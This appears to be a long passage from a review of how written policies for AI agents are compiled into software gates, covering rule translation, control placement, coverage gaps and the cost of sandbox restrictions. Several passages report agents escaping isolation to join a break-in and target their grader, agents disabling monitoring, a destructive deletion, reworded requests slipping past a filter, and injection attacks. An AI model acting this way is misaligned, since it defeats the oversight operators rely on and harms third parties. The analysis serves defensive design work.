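The zeros in the table mean something different from zero violations under a written rule. If agents with a written rule commit no violations in 30 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, and more runs would narrow the estimate. If a gate's code refuses any refund without three entries in the log, no such refund can pass through it, however many runs there are. Repeating the same test doesn't resolve the remaining doubts, such as whether the three entries are the right condition and whether there is another way to pay.

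*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that its gate rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and allowed no deletion outside the permitted area in 1,350 trials. The paper calls this a correctness result, "not a robustness estimate". But files inside the permitted area were lost in 31 of 42 trials that tried to misuse a permission the agent had.

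A result of zero harmful actions can also mean that nothing tested the gate. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* describes an older test of its runtime with six hostile web pages. Three runs on two models ended with no harmful action, but the agents never tried one, so the gate made no decisions. In the main experiment, the useful number was the 65 attempts that the floor stopped.

The number of times a control fires doesn't show whether it was right to fire, so that has to be checked separately. The baggage gate fired 42 times, and would seem badly needed from that count alone.

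How often agents recover after a blocked call is also informative, because no gate guarantees recovery. In the refund study, agents recovered in 6 of 8 blocked trials with the flat list and 8 of 12 with Skilder. *AgentLTL* found that agents rarely repeat a blocked call, but some get stuck. On one airline task, gpt-4o-mini repeatedly ran into a gate and failed all five attempts without finding a permitted way to help the customer.

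## Turning written policy into enforceable checks

Before software can enforce a written rule, someone has to translate it into conditions a program can evaluate. Most rules can be translated at least in part, but few contain all the details a check needs, and a translation can be wrong.

### How many rules software could check

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, sorted 2,116 statements from the rules files of 64 popular code repositories. They classed 1,361 (64%) as behavioural policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on an action. The rest described the project. They then sorted the policies by the kind of check each would need.

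| What a check would have to examine | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, such as reasoning or tone | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One command, file access or connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Several events and their order | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

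For 83% of the policies, software could therefore observe whether an agent complied. The percentages are approximate because language models assigned the categories and people reviewed only a sample of 100 statements. Observable rules can also be imprecise. For example, "Prefer const over let" allows exceptions, but a program that looks for `let` would flag every use.

Zheng and colleagues arrived at 83% by counting rules for which someone could write a check. Yan counted security rules that Claude Code's existing built-in controls could enforce and found only about 4% to 16%, so the two results don't conflict.

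Writing a check usually requires information that the written policy omits. Only 26% of the observable policies name all the commands and files involved. 64% depend on facts about the project, such as which command runs the tests, and 9% on the current task, such as whether the user has approved an update. Judging from the study's totals, only about 80 (13%) of the 607 policies about commands, connections and file access are complete as written.

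To enforce the rule about running tests before a commit, a translator has to decide which command counts as testing, whether the tests must pass, and whether a later edit requires another run. For one project written in Go, the researchers' version blocks `git commit` unless `go test` has finished successfully since the agent last changed a Go file. This check still ignores changes to other kinds of files, and it would apparently accept a test of one small part of the program.

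### Precise and vague rules

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) offers a conceptual framework, without experiments, for deciding which rules to translate into enforceable checks. It places each policy on two scales, one for how precisely the policy is defined and one for how firmly the mechanism enforces it.

A program can exactly enforce a precise rule, such as a list of forbidden words. A vague rule like "Prevent hateful speech" needs a trained classifier, which will sometimes be wrong. To enforce a rule against flattering users, developers can adjust the model's internal activity while it runs, but no available method guarantees the result. Baracaldo considers such probabilistic methods appropriate for vague rules, but calls it "Pretty Please" enforcement to leave a precise rule in a prompt when a firm control exists, and blames this mistake for the Replit deletion.

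Many policies combine precise and vague parts. Baracaldo treats "remove SSN and names" as a concrete rule that pattern matching can enforce. A pattern can find most US social security numbers because they have a fixed format, but names don't, and some, such as Will and May, are also ordinary words. Turning this rule into checks means splitting it and using a different method for each half. Laws such as the EU's data protection regulation need much more splitting before any machine can enforce them.

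IBM's policy system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* similarly gives the model step-by-step playbooks and advice about tools as text, while request filters and human approval of risky tools can stop the agent. In a demonstration, a filter blocks a request to delete every customer contact. A reworded destructive request gets past the filter, but the approval step pauses the agent before it can delete a database.

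### From document to gate

*NOMOS* automates the translation for policies about tool calls. A person first writes a fixed list of conditions for each domain, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and the code that evaluates each one. The person also records which tools can change each condition and which arguments it reads. The system then works as follows:

1. **Split.** A program divides the policy document into clauses.
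2. **Extract.** A language model matches each clause to a condition on the list and to the tools it should restrict. It does this five times, and only matches that a majority of the attempts agree on survive.
3. **Verify.** A program compares each proposed rule with the definitions of the tools, and repairs or discards rules that can't work.
4. **Save.** The program stores each remaining rule with the sentence it came from.
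5. **Replay.** The rules run against records of earlier tasks, to show whether they would have blocked legitimate work.
6. **Enforce.** A gate checks each proposed call against the rules. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims.

The airline policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The model matches it to the basic-economy condition and to the tool that changes flights. The verifier confirms that the tool exists and takes the reservation number needed to check the condition. When the agent later tries to change a flight, the gate looks up the cabin in the recorded reservation and blocks the call if the cabin is basic economy.

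Verification matters because many of the proposed rules can't work. A shop's policy told the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of each conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have proceeded. The verifier removed those two tools from the rule and kept the rest. Other proposed rules required the customer's approval just to look up a flight, or depended on an argument that the tool doesn't have.

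The verifier found defects of this kind in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules. After it also merged duplicates and dropped minority proposals, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked.

The verifier can't detect when a working rule misstates the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that blocks payment requests when a bill is overdue, which is when the company wants to send them. The rule passed every structural check, but the replay revealed the error because the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

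### What the compiled rules achieved

The researchers tested the gate on τ²-Bench with a Gemma model as the agent. They used a separate set of handwritten rules, rather than the gate's own decisions, to determine what counted as a violation.

| Measure | Airline, no gate → gate | Retail, no gate → gate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of executed changes that broke the policy | 66.3% → 2.6% | 30.8% → 6.9% |
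| Changes executed | 353 → 116 | 611 → 582 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |

The differences in task completion could be due to chance. The airline agent also became more consistent over repeated runs, and most of that gain is statistically significant. The compiled airline rules did about as well as both 16 handwritten rules and a set that a more powerful model extracted.

The violation rates without the gate depend heavily on the reading of one sentence in the policy, which requires the agent to list the details of an action and get an explicit "yes" before changing anything. *NOMOS* requires a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline rate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%, and the retail rate from 30.8% to 13.6%. The text supports either reading, but a gate has to apply one of them. In one run, a booking failed because of a formatting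 error, and the gate blocked the retry because the failed attempt had used up the customer's "yes". The agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person.

Most of the 40 remaining retail violations came from missing rules. Twenty-one broke clauses about where a refund may go or about exchanging an item for itself, and the compiler had produced no rule for either. Another 13 arose because the confirmation rule didn't cover the tool that changes a customer's stored address. When a clause is missing from the rules, the gate lets the call through and gives no sign of the gap.

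Automatic repair can also change what a rule means. For the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, the compiler reused a condition from banking that checks for unknown recipients. Most of the Slack tools it restricted have no recipient argument, so the rule never blocked them. The verifier substituted a broader condition, which blocks any channel, person or web address that the user hasn't named. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Without a gate, that rate was 90.5%. Slack tasks often involve acting on something the agent has just read, such as a link in a colleague's message, and the repaired rule blocks these actions along with attacks.

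### Guiding the agent through a procedure

Prohibitions can stop an agent from doing steps out of order, but they don't specify what it should do next. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) translates a whole procedural manual into rules that also track unfinished steps.

Their example is a manual for booking business trips. The agent must check the distance before booking, may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. They write the requirement to check the distance in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events:

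¬book(*x*, *y*) **W** checked(*x*, *y*)

The rule allows a booking from *x* to *y* only after the agent has checked the distance from *x* to *y*. Using the same *x* and *y* in both places ties the check to the route, so checking Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the relevant part of the manual, and suggests the distance check with its arguments filled in. If the agent tries to book a business-class flight without an urgent reason, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests economy. The trip is an open duty, so if the agent tries to finish without booking anything, MENTOR doesn't let it until it reaches a limit on the number of calls.

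On airline tasks adapted from τ²-Bench, the share that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 34% to 61%. On retail tasks, the share for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 23% to 26%, which could be chance.

AgentSpec enforces rules but, unlike MENTOR, doesn't suggest next steps, so comparing the two helps show what guidance adds. The researchers gave AgentSpec rules from their own translation process. On the retail tasks, Gemma 4 succeeded 16% of the time without protection, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR. On tasks from an operations manual, the figures were 51%, 62% and 72%. Guidance may not explain the whole difference, because AgentSpec recognised facts in text by keywords and patterns, while MENTOR used a language model.

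That model also limits what MENTOR can guarantee. It turns the request and any tool results from ordinary language into facts such as "no urgent reason given". MENTOR then applies its rules exactly, but the facts may be wrong. MENTOR also can't handle tasks in which the agent talks with a person, so it couldn't yet enforce a refund policy that depends on a customer's answers.

### Translating the refund policy

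The refund policy that Stettler and colleagues used in their experiment shows where the difficulties lie. Its central rule is that whenever the agent issues a refund of *x*, a ticket exists, the customer has declined the extension, the customer has declined the credit, and *x* is at most $500. For a customer *c*, this becomes

refund(*c*, *x*) → ticket(*c*) ∧ declined(*c*, extension) ∧ declined(*c*, credit) ∧ *x* ≤ 500

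The arrow means "only if", and ∧ means "and". The gate evaluates the right-hand side just before the refund and blocks the call if any part is false. It can read *x* from the call and find the ticket in the company's records. The customer's refusals are harder to check because, like most approvals, they exist only in the conversation.

It is easier to check for "offered", as the guard in that experiment did, because the agent makes each offer through a tool that leaves an entry in the log. Every customer who declined an offer must have received one, so the easier rule allows everything the full rule allows. It also allows refunds that the policy forbids:

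| What happened before a $400 refund, once a ticket existed | Rule that checks offers | Rule that checks refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Customer declined both offers | Allows | Allows |
| Agent recorded both offers and the customer hasn't answered | Allows | Blocks |
| Customer accepted the extension, then the agent recorded a credit offer | Allows | Blocks |
| Customer declined the extension and accepted the credit | Allows | Blocks |

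Checking only the offers enforces the record-keeping but not the offers' purpose. In the last case, the customer would get both a credit and a refund.

The company could check refusals by having the customer press a button or having a language model read the reply. A word search is less reliable. *NOMOS* looks for verbs such as "update" and "pay" to determine whether a user requested certain changes, and it blocked a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" wasn't on its list.

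Even the full formula has gaps. It leaves out the policy's opening step, which is to check what the customer is entitled to. An old ticket about a different problem would satisfy ticket(*c*), and two refunds of $500 would each pass. A better version would tie the ticket and both refusals to one outage *o*, and replace the last condition with

paid(*c*, *o*) + *x* ≤ 500

where paid(*c*, *o*) is the amount already refunded for that outage.

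The formula also doesn't restrict where the money goes. *LedgerAgent* (2026) has a check for this. In one τ²-Bench task, a customer who paid with a gift card asked for $989.70 to be refunded to a Mastercard, but the shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on file. The check compared the proposed card with the recorded payment, blocked the refund, and returned the reason to the agent, which then completed the task correctly.

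"Be respectful" has no such form. It can be written as respectful(*m*) for a message *m*, but no field in a tool call or entry in the company's records determines whether it is true. The company can block a list of insults, but an agent can be contemptuous without using any of them, and might need to quote one when it records a complaint. A person or a guardrail model has to judge the rest.

### When the translation is wrong

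A gate enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong. The airline's policy bans changes to basic economy flights, but another clause lets customers change the cabin if they keep the same flights. The same tool makes both kinds of change, so the compiled rule also blocked these permitted upgrades. An agent that had read both clauses might have worked out the exception, but the gate applied only the compiled rule.

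Zheng and colleagues measured how often translations were too broad or too narrow by having Claude Opus 4.6 translate 38 rules and testing the results on 190 recorded pieces of work. Their system detected 77% of the violations and wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 compliant cases. Overly broad translations caused 17 of those 18 errors. After Claude revised its translations once using the missed violations, detection rose to 95%. The researchers reran only the failed cases, so the revised translations may also have blocked more legitimate work.

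Two correct rules can also conflict. Baracaldo gives the example of an agent that must not send email but must alert an emergency contact if a user is in danger. The verifier in *NOMOS* checks each rule separately for deadlocks, so it misses cases where two rules each block the tool the other requires.

A check that correctly enforces a policy can become wrong when the policy changes. Suppose the company lowers its refund limit from $500 to $300 but doesn't update the gate that enforces it. The gate will still allow a $450 refund, so only the written policy discourages the agent from paying it. If the company raises the limit to $800 instead, the gate will block refunds that the policy now permits, and the agent will receive two contradictory limits. New tools cause a similar problem, because a rule that names the old refund tool doesn't restrict a new one.

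Baracaldo recommends storing policies separately from the application, so that a company can update them without rewriting the software. This doesn't ensure that anyone updates them. Because *NOMOS* saves the source sentence with each rule, a company could automatically list the rules whose sentences have changed. It would still have to look separately for new clauses that have no rule yet.

### Who reviews the rules

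People have a limited role in most of these systems. In *NOMOS*, a person prepares the conditions, but software repairs and rejects the proposed rules without human review. MENTOR uses one language model to translate the manual, another to write test cases, and a third to settle disagreements. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the models doesn't prove that the rules are correct.

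ActPlane lets the working agent write rules that add restrictions, but the agent can't weaken any rules that were in place before it started. A human may not have reviewed those earlier rules either. In one test on 361 safety tasks, a separate agent wrote the rules from the task descriptions alone, and no human adjusted them. The rules stopped 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without them, but also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe.

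Other developers involve people more. According to *NOMOS*, FORGE's developers reviewed their translated policies by hand and also checked them against the original clauses. Winston and colleagues keep a person in the translation process. Reddy and colleagues wrote their airline gates by hand, including the faulty baggage gate.

Human review can miss the same errors as automatic translation. The handwritten airline rules in the *NOMOS* study also wrongly blocked cabin upgrades for basic economy passengers. In a test on recorded calls, the handwritten rules refused all 228 calls that the compiled rules refused, including those that should have been allowed. The researchers found the error only by having another language model read the full policy and checking its objections against the records.

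Reviewers are more likely to find mistakes in a rule if they test it on specific cases, including cases it should allow, than if they only compare its wording with the policy. Estimates of translation costs can leave out the time this testing takes. Zheng and colleagues report that an agent translated all 607 policies about commands, connections and file access for about 3 cents each, compared with roughly $11 each for an engineer. Every translation compiled, but people reviewed only 100 of them.

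## What enforced controls miss and what they cost

A check only covers actions that pass through the place where someone installed it, so it can apply its rule perfectly and still leave the forbidden action possible by another route. Strict controls also make agents more expensive to run and less successful at their tasks. If a rule is mistaken, the control keeps enforcing it until a person corrects it.

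### What a control can check from where it sits

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. Besides making ordinary tool calls, an agent can open a network connection from a script, start a program that keeps running after the call ends, or hand a job to the computer's scheduler. The paper also identifies which paths a control would check from each position that existing products use.

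| Position of the control | Paths it always checks, out of 15 | Example of a path it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers reached over the web | 1 | Tool servers on the agent's own machine |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 (and 1 more blocked outright) | Commands the agent runs |
| Permission checks in the harness, with or without a web gateway | 5 | Network connections opened by a script |
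| Operating system's kernel | 13 | Tools that only change the agent's own memory |

The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every file access and network connection. A control there can detect that a program opened a certain file, but not which tool or conversation led the program to open it. It therefore couldn't enforce a rule such as offering a credit before any refund.

Only controls in the kernel cover these five paths: file and network operations carried out directly by the harness's own code, helper programs on the same machine, scheduled jobs, background programs, and requests that a tool server sends back to the agent. Combining the other controls doesn't cover these paths, but it can increase coverage elsewhere. For example, permission checks in the harness miss direct network connections, which a network block stops, so the two together stop more than either does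 alone. Toyoda and colleagues' conclusion that combining the other controls adds information but not coverage is therefore true of the five paths but too strong in general.

The list is also open to dispute. The researchers give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as their example of a direct operation, but Claude Code in Manual mode asks for approval before most edits, so a harness can check at least some of these operations. They also drew up the list in discussion with language models, so it may be incomplete.

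### Measured coverage

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions through real controls, without a model choosing them. A separate kernel sensor recorded what happened, so the results didn't depend on the controls' own reports. The actions used only four of the 15 paths, and the rest of the analysis is untested.

Permission checks in the harness and a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, opened connections or accessed credentials, took effect without any check.

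ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel, had nearly the opposite result. It checked seven of those eight actions and stopped one of them, but missed all seven tool calls and one network message. A kernel control only checks the events its developers chose to monitor, so it can cover much less than its position in the kernel allows. Together, the two set-ups would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but nobody ran them together.

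The coverage *c* in the earlier formula weights each route by how often agents take it, so it differs from these counts. If an agent does nearly all its work through tool calls, a gateway may cover almost everything in ordinary use. But an attacker, or an agent looking for a way around a denial, is more likely to use the routes it doesn't cover.

### Isolation with openings

In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks, each in an isolated environment. The agents got out through gaps in the isolation. According to published reports summarized in *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), about 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. An independent investigation cited in the paper found that much of the agents' activity targeted the system that graded them rather than the assigned tasks. The investigation also documented refusals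 and restraint.

The incident shows why high average coverage can be misleading when many agents work at once. If one agent finds an opening and can tell the others, they all become more likely to use it, even those that would never have found it themselves. OpenAI later reported that its production prompt and harness reduced the propensity to compromise infrastructure a hundredfold, but an agent that still tries can use any opening that remains.

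### Controls that the agent can alter

A control can also fail because the agent switches it off. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had disabled monitoring during routine coding, one of them after misreading an instruction. A monitor that an agent can disable fails the second condition for a reference monitor, which is that the monitored program must not be able to alter it. Such a monitor protects no better than a written rule against disabling it, since both depend on the agent's compliance.

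The usual remedy is to run the agent under an account that cannot change or disable the control. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Permission Denied*, a study of coding agents. The agents ran as an ordinary user, while the program that filtered their network traffic belonged to the administrator. Every program an agent started had the same limits as the agent.

Before each run, software also tried to break every restriction, and discarded the run if a required test failed. Toyoda and colleagues similarly began measuring only after the control had refused a forbidden test action, because a control can be running without yet enforcing anything. A company can easily run this kind of test before it gives an agent real work.

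### What strict settings cost

Davidovich and colleagues measured how such restrictions affect an agent's work. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling software and setting up a web server. Twelve agents, each a particular model in a particular harness, did every task three times under each of three policies:

- **Open.** The agent had administrator rights, unrestricted network access and a writable file system.
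- **Ordinary user.** The agent had no administrator rights, but network and file access stayed open.
- **Strictest.** The agent could also reach only a fixed list of domains and write only to a few folders, and had no way to regain administrator rights.

Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they encountered them as ordinary errors. Under the strictest policy, every agent's task success rate was 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points lower than under the open policy, and its cost was 16.0% to 167.3% higher.

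The smallest drops in success and the smallest rises in cost occurred in different agents. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, from 82.0% to 74.9%, but the cost of running it through all 89 tasks rose from $46 to $123. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose only from $13.28 to $15.41, while its success rate fell from 71.9% to 53.9%.

Some of the drop in success comes from the tasks and tests rather than the agents. Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy because they required something it forbids. Without them, the drops ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points. In two other tasks, the benchmark's tests rejected correct work because the agent had put a tool in a folder where it was allowed to write, rather than in the usual protected one. Correcting those tests would raise average success under the strictest policy by about one point.

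The next table shows how runs ended on the 82 tasks that were possible under every policy.

| Outcome | Open | Ordinary user | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights caused 5.6 points of the 7.4-point drop in success. If a company's agents already run as ordinary users, also restricting the network and file system would therefore probably reduce their success much less, although the company's costs could still rise considerably.

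The agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. Under the strictest policy, 675 of the 2,051 trials with complete records had at least one denial. The 500 trials with network denials averaged 10.5 of them, while trials with denials of administrator rights averaged 1.4 of those.

The researchers ran Luna on two tasks 100 times under the open policy and 100 times under the strictest. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. The researchers attribute the extra cost almost entirely to workarounds, such as building a tool from its source code when the agent couldn't download it.

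A company can estimate how much a policy will hinder its agents before running them. Terminal-Bench includes a reference solution for each task, and 50 of these still worked under the strictest policy. On those 50 tasks, agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost rose to about 2.6 times the original. The company could therefore test known solutions to its own tasks under the planned policy and expect agents to have the most trouble on tasks where those solutions fail.

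The study measured what the restrictions cost but didn't test how many attacks they would stop. It also didn't test whether describing the policy to the agents would save money. That seems likely, because an agent that knows a site is unreachable has less reason to keep trying it. The researchers work for Accomplish AI, which funded the study.

### When a denial ends the run

The drawbacks of blocking a call also depend on what happens afterward. *AgentLTL* tested two ways of blocking calls on seven models, with 360 runs for each model in each setting. The agents had to follow a prescribed procedure with simple arithmetic tools and give the correct final number.

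In the first setting, called soft-block, the agent received an error after each forbidden call, and the run ended after three violations of the same rule. In the second, block-and-warn, the agent received a warning and the run continued. If the agent's next call repeated the blocked one exactly, the harness treated it as a deliberate override and let it through.

| Model | Correct answers, no blocking | Soft-block | Block-and-warn |
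|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 91.1% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 59.7% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 32.5% | 78.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 50.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 41.9% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 27.5% | 30.0% |

Soft-block lowered average accuracy by about 13 points, whereas block-and-warn raised it by about 2. Block-and-warn isn't strict enforcement, because an agent can insist, but agents rarely did. Soft-block probably did worse mainly because it ends runs in which the agent might have corrected itself.

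Block-and-warn raised average accuracy, but the gain came entirely from two of the seven models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. Accuracy fell for the other five, which contradicts the paper's claim that block-and-warn improves accuracy for most models. Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3-Next-80B did worse with block-and-warn than with soft-block.

Correct denials can lower accuracy, as they did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without blocking, the model nearly always gave the right answer but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of steps. Block-and-warn raised that figure to 66.4% but lowered accuracy by 23 points. In an arithmetic exercise, the order matters only if it changes the answer, so blocking those runs was mostly a loss. The same tradeoff could be worthwhile in medicine, where an agent that recommends the right drug without checking for contraindications has still made a serious mistake.

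Stopping an agent can also cause damage that the blocked call wouldn't have caused. *AgentLTL* warns that ending a run partway through a multi-step procedure can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's old booking and then be blocked from making the new one. A gate could check both steps before allowing the first, or undo the cancellation if the new booking fails.

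### A prohibition can't learn that it is wrong

A control enforces only the rule it has, even when it has full coverage and no side effects. Brennan and colleagues use a mathematical model to compare fixed prohibitions with rules learned from experience. In the model, copies of an agent repeatedly choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. Each time, people reward one of the two actions, and only the copies that chose it survive to be copied again.

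A learning agent starts with an assumption about how often the rule is right. The assumption is worth α imaginary past cases in which completing the task was right and β in which the rule was right. After *n* real cases that all favour the rule, the agent's chance of breaking it is

α / (α + β + *n*)

With α = β = 1, that chance is about 1% after 100 cases and keeps falling, but it never reaches zero. A larger β makes the agent more cautious and slower to change, and an infinite β is a prohibition. A written instruction is a prohibition in this sense only if it lowers the agent's chance of taking the action to exactly zero.

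The table shows outcomes over 139 cases when the rule is always right, and when people want the task done in 5% of cases. Every row except the last uses α = 1.

| Agent's starting assumption | Rule always right: expected violations by one copy | Rule always right: chance of no violation by 100 copies | Rule wrong in 5% of cases: chance that a group of 100 copies survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 4.5 | Under 0.01% | 92% |
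| β = 100 | 0.87 | Under 0.01% | 31% |
| β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

The prohibition never produces a violation, but if the rule is sometimes wrong, the group almost certainly dies out, because every copy refuses the first time people want the task done. Even with a very cautious learner (β = 10,000), a group of 100 copies has a 75% chance of at least one violation when the rule is right, and is about as likely to die out as a group under the prohibition when the rule is wrong.

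Training that rewards only finished tasks can also weaken a learned rule, though it has no effect on a prohibition. In the model, suppose an agent with α = β = 1 has seen 100 cases that favoured the rule before this training starts. It is more likely than not to break the rule within the first 12 training cases, and after 100 it is as likely to break the rule as to follow it.

The model overstates the danger of most prohibitions because it treats them as permanent, whereas a company can change a gate's rules. The gate itself can't learn, but the people who run it can review its denials, as Reddy and colleagues did with their baggage gate. The model also leaves out the option of asking a person, which Brennan and colleagues acknowledge could change the comparison.

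### When an action can't be undone

The main reply to the argument against prohibitions is that some mistakes are too damaging to learn from. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, the company has lost the data by the time anyone can correct the agent. Brennan and colleagues accept that a rule open to revision may offer too little protection when a single violation can't be undone.

An extension of their model shows when a prohibition is worth its price. Suppose a violation is fatal to the copy that commits it, but a copy that refuses when people wanted the task done keeps a share *k* of its offspring. Their formula then implies that always obeying the rule is the best policy as long as

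share of cases in which the rule is wrong ≤ *k*

If a needless refusal reduces the number of offspring by only a tenth (*k* = 0.9), strict obedience is still best even when the rule is wrong in up to 90% of cases. If it reduces the number by nine-tenths (*k* = 0.1), that limit falls to 10%. The exact numbers depend on the model's artificial form of selection, but the general point is that the severity of a violation isn't enough to justify a prohibition. Needless refusals also have to be fairly harmless.

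Many rules about agents meet both conditions, such as bans on deleting production data or its backups, sending passwords outside the company, making payments above a set limit, and changing the agent's own permissions or monitoring. When one of these bans blocks a legitimate action, an employee can usually carry it out later. These rules are also precise enough for software to enforce. At PocketOS, a token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent had learned.

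The reply is weaker when refusing can also cause irreversible harm. In Baracaldo's emergency-contact example, a fixed ban on email could lead to someone's death, so the rule needs an exception or a separate route for emergencies.

The argument for learning applies to rules whose exceptions are common or hard to list in advance, and whose violations a company can correct. Examples include rules about how much an agent may infer from a vague request, when it should pass a customer to a colleague, and which coding conventions suit a new part of a project. A prohibition in these cases would block a lot of useful work to prevent errors that a reviewer can fix.

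Some policies need both enforced controls and instructions. A gate can enforce a cap on refunds, but in the study by Stettler and colleagues, agents also issued refunds that were under the cap but that the policy forbade. A company could enforce the cap, let the agent judge unusual cases below it, and correct the agent's instructions as it finds mistakes.

A company can also change which argument applies by making an action reversible, as Railway does by delaying volume deletion for 48 hours. With that delay, a company can ban only permanent deletion and let agents remove test volumes without asking each time.
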